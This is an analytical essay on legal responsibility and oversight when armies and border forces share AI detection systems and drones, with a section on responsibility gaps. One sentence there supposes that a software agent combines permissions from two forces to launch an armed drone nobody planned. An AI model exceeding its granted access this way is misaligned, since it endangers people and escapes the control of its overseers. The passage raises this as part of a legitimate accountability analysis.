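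When a state gives notice that a police or paramilitary force is part of its armed forces, the enemy can know which uniforms belong to combatants. States can give this notice in advance. Belgium and France did so when they joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, declaring that their armed forces included their gendarmeries, which are police forces with military status. Most lawyers do not think a missing notice makes guards civilians if they are fighting under army command. Ukraine and Russia are parties to the Protocol, but the United States and India are not. The rule also does not apply to internal conflicts, such as India's operations against insurgents in its north-east, because the law gives nobody combatant status in those conflicts.

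Bringing the guards into the armed forces changes their status but not that of the people they police. A Ukrainian border guard drone crew may attack a Russian soldier in the morning. If that evening the same crew sees a Ukrainian man trying to cross a river to avoid military service, it may only help a patrol stop him. The drone therefore needs rules for both situations on the same day.

Equipment can become a target even if its owners remain police. The treaty lets an enemy attack objects whose use makes an effective contribution to military action, if destroying them would bring a definite military advantage. A border tower that sends detections to an army's strike network could meet that test. If Finland or Poland connected its border guards' towers to NATO's planned network, an enemy in a war would probably have lawful grounds to attack the towers. The enemy would still have to count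 the police officers inside when judging whether the expected civilian harm was excessive.

### Command responsibility for a shared machine

Command responsibility lets a court punish a superior for crimes that subordinates committed. It applies to war crimes and other international crimes, so it would normally not cover a single wrongful shooting on a peacetime border, where ordinary criminal law applies. To convict a military commander on this basis at the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor has to prove that subordinates under the commander's effective control committed a crime, that the commander knew or should have known of it, and that the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it. The crime must also have resulted from the commander's failure to control the subordinates properly.

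Suppose an army battalion has operational control of a border guard crew with an armed drone during a war. The interior ministry's technical office configures the model that labels people as fighters. After an update, the model starts labeling farmers carrying long tools as fighters, and the crew, trusting it, kills two of them.

A superior is liable under this doctrine only if a subordinate committed a crime, so on these facts a court would probably never examine the commander's conduct. The crew honestly believed that the farmers were fighters, and an honest mistake is not normally a war crime. The machine cannot commit a crime either, because it has no intent in the legal sense.

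If the crew learns about the farmers the next day but keeps approving the same kind of alert for a week, it may by then be committing a crime, although courts differ on whether recklessness is enough.

| Element | Battalion commander, who tasks the drone | Head of the technical office, who configures it |
|---|---|---|
| Effective control | Yes, if able to stop the flights and report the crew | Probably not, since the office cannot give the crew orders |
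| Knew or should have known | Has the strike reports, but perhaps not the model's error rate | Has the error rate, but perhaps not the strike reports |
| Failed to prevent or punish | Could have grounded the drone or asked for an investigation | Could have reversed the update, but had no power to punish |

Effective control means the practical ability to prevent or punish crimes, whatever the formal chain of command. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the *Čelebići* case that influence over people is not enough without that ability. The official who caused the error is therefore probably not liable under the doctrine of command responsibility, however careless the update was. That official could still be liable under national law for negligence, or as an accomplice if the office knew that its settings were helping the crew commit a crime.

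The commander's liability depends on knowledge. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) recommends that Danish commanders receive enough information about an AI system's training, testing and risks to meet the legal standard expected of them. When two forces are involved, one ministry has to pass this information to the other after every update. A commander who receives it can no longer plead ignorance, which gives some officers a reason not to ask for it. The "should have known" standard partly removes that incentive, because a court may ask why a commander made no inquiries when the strike reports listed two dead farmers.

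A divided command can make the last element, the failure to prevent or punish, harder to prove. Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, sent troops to support the president of the Central African Republic, where they murdered, raped and looted. The International Criminal Court convicted him in 2016, but its appeals judges acquitted him in 2018 by three votes to two. They held, among other things, that the trial judges had not properly considered how hard it was for a distant commander to investigate troops in another country. An interior ministry that has lent crews to an army at the front could make a similar argument.

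### The state answers for both ministries

The articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001 treat the conduct of any state organ as an act of the state, whatever the organ's function or rank. The state's responsibility under international law is therefore the same whether an army, a border agency or a provincial police force made the mistake. The state also answers for officials who exceed their authority or disobey instructions, as long as they were acting in an official capacity.

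A state cannot shift blame to a particular ministry, because a government could then arrange its ministries so that none was fully responsible for anything dangerous. A foreign government whose citizen dies at the border has to show that the state's conduct broke an obligation, such as the duty not to take life arbitrarily, but it doesn't have to find out who set the drone's threshold. The state cannot answer that the army acted properly on the border agency's data. It also cannot blame the manufacturer, since its own officials chose to use the machine.

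State responsibility creates duties between states, such as stopping the conduct and paying compensation, but it does not punish any official and may not help the victim's family in a national court. In the United States, a negligence claim against federal employees normally becomes a claim against the United States itself, so the family does not have to choose which department to sue. But the government is immune for many decisions that involve policy judgment, and it might argue that choosing an alert threshold is one of them. In *Hernández v. Mesa* (2020), the Supreme Court refused to let the parents of a Mexican boy sue the Border Patrol agent who had shot him across the border from El Paso.

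### Responsibility gaps and many hands

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines can leave nobody to blame. People are normally responsible for a machine because they control it and can predict what it will do. If a machine keeps learning after delivery, neither its maker nor its user can fully predict its behaviour, so blaming either for what the machine learned seems unfair.

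Robert Sparrow applied this idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous weapon deliberately attacks soldiers who have surrendered. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame. The programmers could not control what the weapon learned, and they may have warned that it could choose wrong targets. The commander ordered the mission but not the killing, and could not have predicted it. The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless. Sparrow argues that a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death, and concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

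Johannes Himmelreich (2019) argues that the commander has control, because whether the weapon causes harm depends on the commander's decision to send it. He holds that this can be enough for moral responsibility even if the commander cannot predict each act. His argument is strong when the commander knows the weapon's error rate, and weaker when the other force has just changed the software without saying so.

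Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) think Sparrow asks the wrong question. They focus on whether the weapon distributes risk fairly, and think a society may accept a small rate of unforeseeable deaths if it regulates how companies design and build the machines. People already accept a similar arrangement for aircraft and medicines, though families of the dead may find it unsatisfying.

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015) propose that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. Two forces could easily write this into a loan agreement. But it would mean little if the person who signed could not see the settings or ground the machine, and no criminal court would convict someone on a signature alone.

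The problem of many hands is older than learning machines. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named it in 1980 in an article on the moral responsibility of public officials. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the outcome. Thompson preferred to examine each official's own contribution, including what the official knew and could have done, rather than blame whoever is at the top or the whole organisation. Blaming those at the top punishes people who may have had little to do with the decision, and blaming the organisation lets each member escape. He also rejected the excuse that someone else would have done the same thing.

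One way to tell the two problems apart is to imagine that investigators have a complete record of what each person did and knew. If they could then name people who acted badly, it is the problem of many hands. If everyone acted reasonably and the machine still did something terrible that nobody could have foreseen, it is a responsibility gap.

By this test, most failures in a divided chain of command are cases of many hands. A complete record of the Fort Hancock shoot-down would probably show who at CBP launched the drone without notice and who in the task force approved the shot. In the earlier example of the borrowed drone, it would show that a CBP supervisor raised the threshold without telling the soldiers. In the case of the farmers, it would show who released the update, who read the strike reports, and whether either of them called the other. The machines in these cases worked more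 or less as configured. Their models change when somebody installs a new version, whereas Matthias's machines learn in the field.

The two problems need different remedies. A ban on learning weapons would address Sparrow's worry but would not have prevented the loss of the CBP drone at Fort Hancock. The problem of many hands requires shared logs, a named owner for each setting and a duty to tell the other force about changes. None of this works if the record is incomplete, or if each ministry holds half of it and doesn't have to share it with the other.

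A true responsibility gap can still occur, for example when a detection model fails in a way that no reasonable test before use would have revealed. Software agents come closer to Matthias's case because they can find a route to their goal that nobody planned. If an agent combined permissions from two forces to launch an armed drone, each force might honestly say that its own permissions were harmless. But someone gave the agent access to both systems, and investigators could ask whether that person had checked what the combined permissions allowed.

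## Who approves, inspects and investigates AI systems used by two forces

Those investigators would need the right to read both forces' records. Most governments set up separate inspectors and committees for each ministry, so a shared system can pass every check on each side without anyone examining the connection between the two forces. The table lists the main American bodies.

| Stage | Military side | Border side | What falls between |
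|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | Senior Pentagon officials, for some autonomous weapons | DHS's chief AI officer, for AI that affects rights or safety | Whether the two forces can use the system safely together |
| Checks during use | The Pentagon's test office and inspector general | DHS's inspector general and acquisition oversight staff | Alerts, settings and flight notices that pass between the forces |
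| Inquiry after an incident | The Pentagon's inspector general and the armed services committees | DHS's inspector general and the homeland security committees | One account of what both forces knew and did |

The FAA can look at both forces where aircraft are at risk, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) can audit both for Congress.

### Approval before use

The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Such a weapon generally needs approval from three of the department's most senior officials before development and again before fielding. It must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not say what level is appropriate. A large enough change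 to the weapon's algorithms or intended targets requires a new review. The deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

On a border, the exemptions from senior review matter more than the rule requiring it. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected are exempt. So are supervised weapons that protect a base from sudden attack, provided they target objects and not people. Much of counter-drone defence fits this second exemption. The laser used in Texas probably falls under the first. CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon* describes a test in which soldiers followed a drone on a camera feed, steering with an Xbox controller, and fired once they had it in sight. The directive does not cover unarmed drones, towers and data platforms, even if soldiers shoot because of what they show.

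All three reviewers work for the Pentagon, so their approval is an internal control, not oversight. A 2024 law requires the department to report to Congress each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved, but the report goes to the defence committees.

DHS's rules are mainly about how AI affects people. Its Directive 139-08, issued in January 2025, bars staff from using an AI output as the only basis for an arrest, a search or another enforcement action. The White House budget office's rules cover most federal agencies. The current version, memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, replaced a Biden administration memo from the year before. M-25-21 classifies AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect someone's rights or safety. An agency has to test such a system before using it, assess its effects, train the operators, keep a human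 in charge and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, though their chief AI officers can grant waivers.

The memorandum does not apply to AI that is part of a national security system. By law, that term includes systems used to command military forces, systems that form part of a weapon, and most classified systems. Northern Command's Maven almost certainly qualifies, and a CBP tower normally does not. If the tower sends an alert to Maven, which combines it with other records to produce a score, the memorandum covers the tower's model but not the step that produced the score. A Border Patrol agent who stops a truck because of that score is relying on AI that nobody had to assess for its effect on the driver. CBP could assess its own use of the score, but it would need test results from the military, which has no evident duty to supply them.

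The exemption also means that the Pentagon does not have to list its AI uses individually, whereas DHS must publish a list of its own. A journalist can therefore look up the tower, but not necessarily the platform that receives its detections.

A shared system may need little approval. Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply to the drone that CBP lent to an army company for one night, because the drone is unarmed. DHS's rules apply to CBP's ordinary use of the drone, but they don't require anyone to test whether soldiers who have never seen the console understand its alerts.

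The El Paso laser went in the other direction, from the military to CBP. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth approved the loan himself, according to officials who spoke to the Washington Post and are cited in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's Hi-Tech Laser Weapon Behind Airport Chaos*. The rules that came with the laser were hard to follow even inside the Pentagon. In its *Management Advisory* (2026), issued a few weeks before the loan became public, the Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG) counted more than 20 department documents on using counter-drone systems in the United States. Most are secret, so CBP's crews may not have been able to read all the rules governing the laser.

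More bases will soon need such approvals. Under a law passed in December 2025 and new guidance from Hegseth, the heads of the military services can decide which sites may use counter-drone equipment without asking the FAA. In Breaking Defense's *As Dems push for briefing on El Paso incident*, the general in charge of the Pentagon's counter-drone task force explains that each base commander then writes a defence plan and coordinates it with the FAA. He acknowledged that having more sites could be a challenge. In describing the process, he does not mention commanders asking the local Border Patrol office what it flies nearby.

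### Checks during use

A system whose software changes every few months needs repeated testing, because a test before deployment reveals little about later versions. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is one of the main bodies that does this on the military side. It assesses whether weapons work under realistic conditions and reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary. In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 people to 46, saying that much of its work duplicated testing elsewhere in the department. That may be true of some weapons, but the office is more independent of the programmes it assesses than the services' own testers are.

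DHS also cut its oversight staff. In March 2025 it closed its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, which investigated complaints about the department's conduct, but after a lawsuit it kept the office running with far fewer staff. In October 2025 it dissolved the office that supervised its largest purchases. GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026) found that officials were still unsure in January 2026 how much supervision the department would provide, and that DHS had restored at least one part of the office by May. Eight of the 27 programmes in the assessment lost at least a fifth of their staff in fiscal year 2025. Meanwhile, DHS set up an office to buy and deploy drones and counter-drone equipment rapidly, according to FedScoop's *DHS launches drone-focused office ahead of World Cup, America250*.

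The defence and homeland security secretaries can each stop an inquiry by their department's inspector general on certain security grounds, but they must tell Congress when they do. Informal pressure leaves less of a record. In February 2026, DHS reportedly demanded a list of its inspector general's open investigations, days after he had announced reviews of its immigration work, including how it manages biometric data (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *DHS Inspector General launches investigations into ICE, CBP*). Such a list would let the department prepare its answers.

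Inspectors general have done useful work on one force at a time. DHS's inspector general reported on the Border Patrol's small drones and was evaluating its counter-drone equipment in 2025, before the laser arrived. The transport department's inspector general audited how the FAA coordinates with the agencies that use counter-drone equipment. AIN's *DOT IG Critical of FAA's Counter-UAS Measure Oversight* (2022) reported, four years before the El Paso closure, that the audit found the FAA lacked resources for the job.

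GAO can follow a joint operation across departments. It has reviewed the Pentagon's spending on support for DHS at the border, and reported that defence officials were writing standard procedures for managing those costs, partly because staff turn over often. But the review did not cover shared data or flights.

### The response to the Texas incidents

In February 2026, CBP fired a borrowed laser near El Paso, and troops later shot down a CBP drone near Fort Hancock. The incidents tested all of these bodies at once. Within days, the top Democrats on three House committees, Rick Larsen (Transportation), Bennie Thompson (Homeland Security) and Adam Smith (Armed Services), wrote jointly to the secretaries of defence, homeland security and transportation. According to Breaking Defense, they demanded a classified briefing and said they understood that the laser's users had skipped the required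 coordination with the FAA.

The letter covered the right departments, but the members who wrote it belonged to the minority party and could only request documents, because the committee majorities controlled the subpoenas. After the Fort Hancock shootdown, Larsen, Thompson and another House Democrat said that the White House had sidestepped a bipartisan bill, written by three committees, that would have trained counter-drone operators and addressed poor coordination between the Pentagon, DHS and the FAA (quoted in Muntean, Skores and Dautrich, *Pentagon shoots down US Customs and Border Protection drone with laser system*).

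On 26 February, the Senate Armed Services Committee publicly questioned Mark Ditlevson, a Pentagon official, at his confirmation hearing for the department's top homeland defence post. "This was not a failure," he said of El Paso, according to Roll Call's *Senators question Pentagon official over El Paso airspace closure* (2026). He said the Pentagon had shared technical data with the FAA for over 14 months and had notified it before firing the laser. Senator Tim Kaine pointed to reports that the notice came only minutes beforehand. Ditlevson had reportedly supported using the laser despite the FAA's concerns, so he was not a neutral witness.

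The FAA, by contrast, said the Pentagon had not given it the data it needed for a safety assessment, and its administrator told lawmakers in a closed briefing that El Paso "was not well coordinated", according to a letter from the Office of Senator Duckworth (2026). Emails and data transfers would show which agency was right, but neither has published them.

On 4 March, officials briefed a small group of senators behind closed doors. The Commerce Committee's Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, and its senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, were both critical afterwards. Cruz said that coordination "fell far below what should have happened", according to DefenseScoop's *Senators criticize agencies over dual counter-drone incidents in Texas*. A week later, Cantwell wrote to the heads of four departments and the FAA. In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, she asked for a briefing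 by 25 March on what they had done to fix the process. She also asked who should have the authority to use the laser.

Senator Tammy Duckworth went further. In mid-February she had told reporters that she would rather the agencies "just started talking to each other" than pass a new law. On 13 March, after the second incident, she asked the inspectors general of the defence, homeland security and transport departments to investigate jointly. She wanted them to examine the decisions and documents behind both incidents, whether officials had obeyed the law, the risks to civilian aircraft, and what should change, including possible discipline. She also asked them to check whether the administration had classified too much, since it had said the incidents were classified.

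There appears to be no public reply from the inspectors general and no public sign of a joint inquiry. President Trump had dismissed the inspectors general of the Pentagon and the transport department in January 2025, and the transport department still had only an acting one when the request arrived.

On 20 April the Pentagon's inspector general started his own project to check whether the military services were following the counter-drone task force's policies. In June he changed its aim. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems (C-UAS)* (2026) announces a search for gaps in how the military's counter-drone systems work together. The evaluation could produce useful findings about displays that fail to show friendly aircraft. But all 28 addressees are defence offices, and the announcement mentions neither Texas nor CBP, so an inspector could complete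 the evaluation without asking why CBP's flight was missing from the soldiers' screen.

An unnamed Pentagon official told the New York Times that a preliminary internal report on Fort Hancock says CBP did not notify the military of its flight, according to Flying's *Pentagon Anti-Drone Laser Prompts 2nd Texas Airspace Closure*. This fits every other account, but it is a Pentagon official's account of what CBP did wrong, and it leaves open what the crew checked before firing.

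A joint inquiry would not have been unusual. In 2008 Congress passed a law requiring one into the government's warrantless surveillance programme, and five inspectors general published a joint report the next year. The independent National Transportation Safety Board offers another model. It examined both the Army and the FAA after an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. As Duckworth's letter notes, the board found that poor communication between the Pentagon and the FAA was among the causes. But the board investigates accidents, and deliberately destroying a small drone without hurting anyone probably doesn't count as one under its rules.

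The agencies responded with agreements. The FAA (2026) named only itself and the Pentagon as parties to April's agreement on the laser's safety. On 9 November, the government announced a memorandum signed by the departments of defence, transportation, homeland security, energy and justice. According to DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026), the FAA will quickly review proposed counter-drone systems, including users' precautions for keeping them clear of other aircraft, and can still restrict airspace if it finds those precautions inadequate.

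The November memorandum also includes DHS, but it came more than eight months after Fort Hancock and eleven weeks after soldiers began using the laser regularly. The agencies have not published its text, and the announcement covers aviation safety but not the notice that CBP and JTF-SB must give each other. Pressure from Congress probably helped speed up the safety work, but nine months after the first shot, no public document shows who made which mistake.

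### Air Force crews on CIA missions

American committees have divided responsibility for a shared machine before. From 2004 the CIA ran a covert drone campaign in Pakistan, while the military flew the same types of drone over Afghanistan and Iraq. In April 2014 The Guardian, citing the new documentary *Drone*, reported that regular Air Force crews from the 17th Reconnaissance Squadron in Nevada flew the CIA's aircraft.

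The intelligence committees of Congress oversaw strikes that such a crew carried out under CIA authority, while the armed services committees oversaw similar strikes under military authority. The legal basis of the mission, not the crew's uniform, determined which committees were responsible. The Senate Intelligence Committee's staff visited CIA headquarters every month to watch video of strikes and question officials, which is closer scrutiny than most military operations get. But the armed services committees, which funded the crews and oversaw their training and discipline, had no comparable view of what those crews did for the CIA.

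When President Obama tried to move the strikes to the military in 2013, the committees disagreed. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, doubted that the military would be as careful. Senator John McCain of the Armed Services Committee wanted the transfer. Congress reportedly blocked the transfer in January 2014 through a secret annex to a spending law. The senators' views on safety are hard to separate from their interest in having their own committees oversee the programme.

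Congress narrowed the gap from the military side. A law passed in December 2013 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees promptly after lethal operations outside areas of active fighting. The Senate also reserves seats on its Intelligence Committee for members of several other committees, including Armed Services, so a few senators can see both military and intelligence operations. Duckworth is in a similar position on drones over the border because she sits on the Armed Services and Commerce committees, though neither has primary responsibility for CBP.

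The border mission is far less secret than the CIA's campaign was, but oversight can be divided in the same way on an ordinary shift. When a soldier watches a CBP camera, the armed services committees oversee the soldier and the homeland security committees oversee the camera.

### A shared platform under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used *exclusively* for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. It lists several uses in migration and border control as high-risk, including AI that detects, recognises or identifies people. A tower that labels a shape "person" for a border patrol probably meets that description.

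An introductory passage in the Act covers systems that serve both purposes. The table shows how it would apply to a platform that an army and a border guard might share.

| Arrangement | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| The army alone uses the platform, for defence | No |
| A company sells one platform to both forces | Yes, to the product and to the border guards' use; the army's own defence use stays outside |
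| The army lends its platform to the border guards for a week | Yes, to the border use, and the border guards have to make sure it complies |
| The border guards' towers send alerts to the army's platform | Yes, to the towers; no, to what the army does with the alerts for defence |

A government could try to avoid the Act by declaring the whole border a matter of national security. Poland and Lithuania, for instance, describe migration organised by Belarus as a hybrid attack. But the Act exempts only systems used "exclusively" for such purposes, which is hard to argue when the same system also guides patrols to ordinary smugglers. The EU's highest court has held, in cases about telephone data, that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security.

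The maker of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, test its accuracy, and build it so that people can oversee it and it keeps logs. For border systems the maker normally does the required assessment itself, so this approval is also internal. Border guards who use the system must assign trained people to oversee it and assess its effect on fundamental rights. A substantial change that the maker's original assessment did not foresee requires a new assessment by the maker. Raising an alert threshold within its planned range would probably not count as a substantial change, although in the earlier example it left 12 more people undetected in one night.

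The outside inspector is the national data protection authority or a similarly independent body. It can demand documents and test the system, and the maker must report serious incidents to it. It cannot inspect how the army's platform handles an alert if the army uses the alert only for defence. Additional Protocol I requires most EU states to review whether each new weapon would be lawful, but each state runs its own review and few publish the results.

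None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July moved the date for border control to 2 December 2027. Public authorities may have longer for older systems, because the original Act gave them until August 2030. A border guard and an army that connect their systems now could therefore run them for years before these rules give an inspector any power over them.

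Frontex, the EU's border agency, has a fundamental rights officer, who is independent of the agency's director and has at least 40 monitors. The officer can investigate, handle complaints and advise the director to suspend an operation, but cannot order a suspension. The European Data Protection Supervisor checks how Frontex handles personal data. In early 2025 it reprimanded the agency for automatically passing data on suspects to Europol, the EU's police agency, without checking whether each transfer was necessary.

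The rights officer's authority is roughly limited to activities in which Frontex itself is involved. In June 2023, the *Adriana*, a fishing boat full of migrants that a Frontex plane had spotted, sank off Greece. The officer concluded that the Greek authorities appeared to have declared a rescue too late, but could not discipline anyone in Greece. A Greek naval prosecutor brought charges against 17 coast guards two years later. The Polish government turned down Frontex's help on its border with Belarus, where thousands of soldiers joined the border guards in 2021, so there was no Frontex operation there for the monitors to observe.

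### Separate committees in India

India has no general AI law, and the ministries approve military and border systems internally. In October 2024 the armed forces published a framework for judging whether their AI systems are trustworthy. It is guidance that covers the Army, but no public equivalent appears to cover the BSF.

Parliament's standing committee on defence examines the Army, and its committee on home affairs examines the BSF. As with the Assam Rifles, home ministry officials cannot answer to the home affairs committee for the orders the Army gives BSF troops on the Line of Control. The Comptroller and Auditor General audits both ministries, and parliament's Public Accounts Committee can follow up those audits, so these two bodies could trace a shared system from purchase to use.

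India's Right to Information Act largely exempts the BSF and the Assam Rifles, except for allegations of corruption or human rights violations. The Army has no such exemption, although it can refuse requests on security grounds. A citizen asking about a shared surveillance system may therefore be more likely to get an answer from the Army than from the BSF or the Assam Rifles. The National Human Rights Commission cannot itself investigate complaints about the armed forces, which for this purpose include the BSF. It can only ask the government for a report and make recommendations.

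The Supreme Court and the state high courts can hear claims against either force. Prosecutions are harder, because under the special powers laws that apply in Kashmir and parts of the north-east, a court needs the central government's permission to try members of either force for acts done under those laws. In December 2021, Army special forces in Nagaland shot at a truck carrying coal miners they had mistaken for insurgents. State police investigated and charged 30 soldiers. The defence ministry refused permission to prosecute, and in September 2024 the Supreme Court closed the case, which can resume only if the ministry grants permission. If a shared detection model had mislabelled the truck, the trial would have been the most likely place for the model's settings to become public.

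No published report by either committee or the auditor appears to examine an AI system that the Army and the BSF both use. This may be partly because the home ministry has yet to build most of the Smart Border, which leaves little to audit.

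## What one chain of command gains and loses against two

If one minister commanded both an army and a border force, investigators would have a single set of records, but they would lose the second ministry, whose officials are often the only outsiders who know the work well enough to object. Governments argued over this trade-off long before AI, and economists and political scientists have analysed parts of it formally.

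### The case for one chain

A commander who controls both forces does not have to wait for anyone's consent, so the counter-drone crew with 50 seconds to act could use all of them on the target. The commander can also order every unit to use the same alert threshold, software version and list of friendly aircraft, so that a soldier and a border guard watching the same ridge see the same alerts. If a machine then kills a farmer, it is clear who had the power to prevent it.

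A single command makes common procedures and clear blame possible but does not guarantee them. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The fighters, the helicopters and the radar plane overhead all belonged to one task force under one commander. But nobody had told the helicopter crews to switch to the identification code that the fighters expected inside the zone, and the two groups were using different radio frequencies. Scott Snook, an Army officer who studied the case in *Friendly Fire* (2000), found that over three quiet years the units had drifted away from their common procedures. Having one commander did not make blame clear either. A court martial tried one controller from the radar plane and acquitted him.

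### The case for two chains

A second force may know something the first does not. At Fort Hancock, a call to CBP before firing would probably have provided new information about whose drone it was, rather than just a second opinion on the same evidence.

Separate chains of command also help keep soldiers out of police work, and some evidence suggests this matters. In an experiment in Cali, Colombia, soldiers patrolled randomly chosen areas with high crime. Robert Blair and Michael Weintraub (2023) found little sign that the patrols reduced crime, and some sign that crime rose after the patrols ended. Residents also reported more abuses, mostly by police officers rather than soldiers. These findings from a city may not apply to borders, but they give reason to doubt that adding soldiers improves policing.

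The last argument against a single chain of command is that it concentrates power. A minister in charge of both forces could send army drones over a protest, give the police the video and change the alert settings, all without asking anyone outside the chain. With two ministries, one can refuse the other's request. Similarly, many governments keep armed forces outside the army because they fear a coup. Erica De Bruin (2018) found that coups were less likely to succeed against governments with such forces, but that creating a new force raised the risk of an attempt the following year. Two ministries are a weaker check on a president or prime minister, who can usually replace both ministers.

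### What a second check is worth

In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau argued that overlapping agencies can be useful, like the backup parts that engineers build into machines. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Jonathan Bendor's later example of a car with two brake circuits. If each circuit independently fails one time in ten, both fail only one time in a hundred.

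Landau's argument assumes that failures are independent and that either part can do the job alone. With weapons, the job might be to fire or to hold fire. If either force may fire without the other, the two will rarely let a real attacker through, but each can also make a fatal mistake alone. If both must consent, they will make fewer fatal mistakes but let more attackers through.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each chain of command stops 80 per cent of wrongful engagements and wrongly blocks 10 per cent of rightful ones. If both chains must consent and their errors are independent, the share of wrongful engagements that go ahead falls from 20 per cent under one chain to 4 per cent under two, because both must fail to stop them. The share of rightful engagements that go ahead also falls, from 90 per cent to 81 per cent, because both must approve them.

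| Arrangement | Wrongful engagements stopped | Rightful engagements blocked | Wrongful engagements stopped if half come from a shared error that neither chain can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | 80% | 10% | 40% |
| Two chains, both must consent | 96% | 19% | 48% |
| Two chains, either may fire alone | 64% | 1% | 32% |

Two chains are therefore safer for bystanders only if each can stop the other. In the Texas incidents, the troops and the CBP crew could each fire without the other's consent, so the arrangement was closer to the bottom row.

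The value of the second check also depends on how common wrongful engagements are. If 100 of every 1,000 proposed engagements are wrongful, requiring the second consent stops 16 more of them and blocks 81 more rightful ones. At that rate, the extra check makes sense if a wrongful engagement is more than about five times as bad as a blocked rightful one. On a border where most people are civilians, a wrongful engagement usually will be that much worse. At a base under drone attack, blocking a rightful shot may cause more deaths than firing a mistaken one. If only 10 in 1,000 are wrongful, the check blocks about 56 rightful engagements for each additional wrongful one it stops.

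### When each force leaves the checking to the other

Duty officers, unlike brake circuits, are aware of each other. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tested whether people check less when someone else is checking too. They gave 36 people, nearly all students, a simulated job in a chemical plant's control room. Participants had to verify an automated system's decisions by opening the raw data behind them, while also doing two other tasks. Half of them believed that a partner at the next workstation was checking the same system.

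People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of 144 decisions (78 per cent), while those with a partner each checked about 85 (59 per cent). Together, two partners covered 125 (87 per cent), and Cymek and colleagues could not rule out that this advantage over a single person was due to chance. But the experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a modest gain. The automated system never made an error, so the study measured effort rather than how many errors people caught.

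In the example above, two chains that each stopped 59 per cent of wrongful engagements would together stop about 83 per cent, barely more than one careful chain. If each stopped less than about 55 per cent, together they would do worse than one careful chain. Officers in two ministries might not relax this much, because the participants knew that only their joint result counted. An army officer and a border guard answer to different superiors, and each can expect blame for a personal lapse. No experiment appears to have tested the effect of that difference.

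Scott Sagan similarly warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards at nuclear sites can reduce security. One of his calculations assumes that a single guard is 75 per cent effective and that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, points out that a force of six would then be useless, and that no public data support the 15-point figure. He finds it more plausible that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by a percentage of its current level, and in his example of a 15 per cent reduction, the force's effectiveness never collapses.

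The disagreement makes little difference for two guards. A pair is 84 per cent effective under Sagan's assumption and about 87 per cent effective under Bunn's, compared with 75 per cent for one guard. Relaxed checking is therefore a better argument against many overlapping agencies than against two.

*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models a political leader who decides how many agencies should handle a task. Each agency has its own policy preferences and chooses how much effort to make. A second agency can help when the agencies' aims differ from the leader's. It helps less if even one agency largely shares the leader's aims, and several agencies may achieve less than one if each leaves the work to the others. Ting also finds that a second agency can be unnecessary if the leader can take the task away from the first. Few governments could credibly threaten to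 remove their army from border duty during a crisis, so this exception probably applies more to border police than to soldiers.

A backup can also encourage people to take more risks, as Sagan argues in passages that Farnam Street reproduces. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, the rocket maker's managers stopped opposing a launch in freezing weather after an official reminded them that each joint had a second seal. The cold had weakened both seals. Similarly, an army commander might approve faster, more automatic engagements because the border agency is supposed to catch mistakes.

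### Errors that both forces inherit

The two shuttle seals failed from the same cause, which engineers call a common-mode failure. Sagan illustrates this with aircraft engines. An extra engine can keep a plane flying if another stops, but it can also explode and destroy the rest. In his example, 40 per cent of engine failures do this, and beyond a certain number of engines, adding another makes the plane less safe. Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave its 777 two engines instead of three.

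Two chains of command can fail in the same way if they share a data platform. Suppose the platform mislabels a shepherd as an armed smuggler. When an army officer asks the border agency to confirm this, the agency's officer sees the same label on the same platform and agrees. Each officer then has what looks like independent confirmation.

In the last column of the table, half of all wrongful engagements start this way, and the second check's benefit falls from 16 percentage points to 8, while it still blocks the same number of rightful engagements. If 100 in 1,000 proposals are wrongful, the second chain now blocks about ten rightful engagements for every additional wrongful one it stops, twice as many as before.

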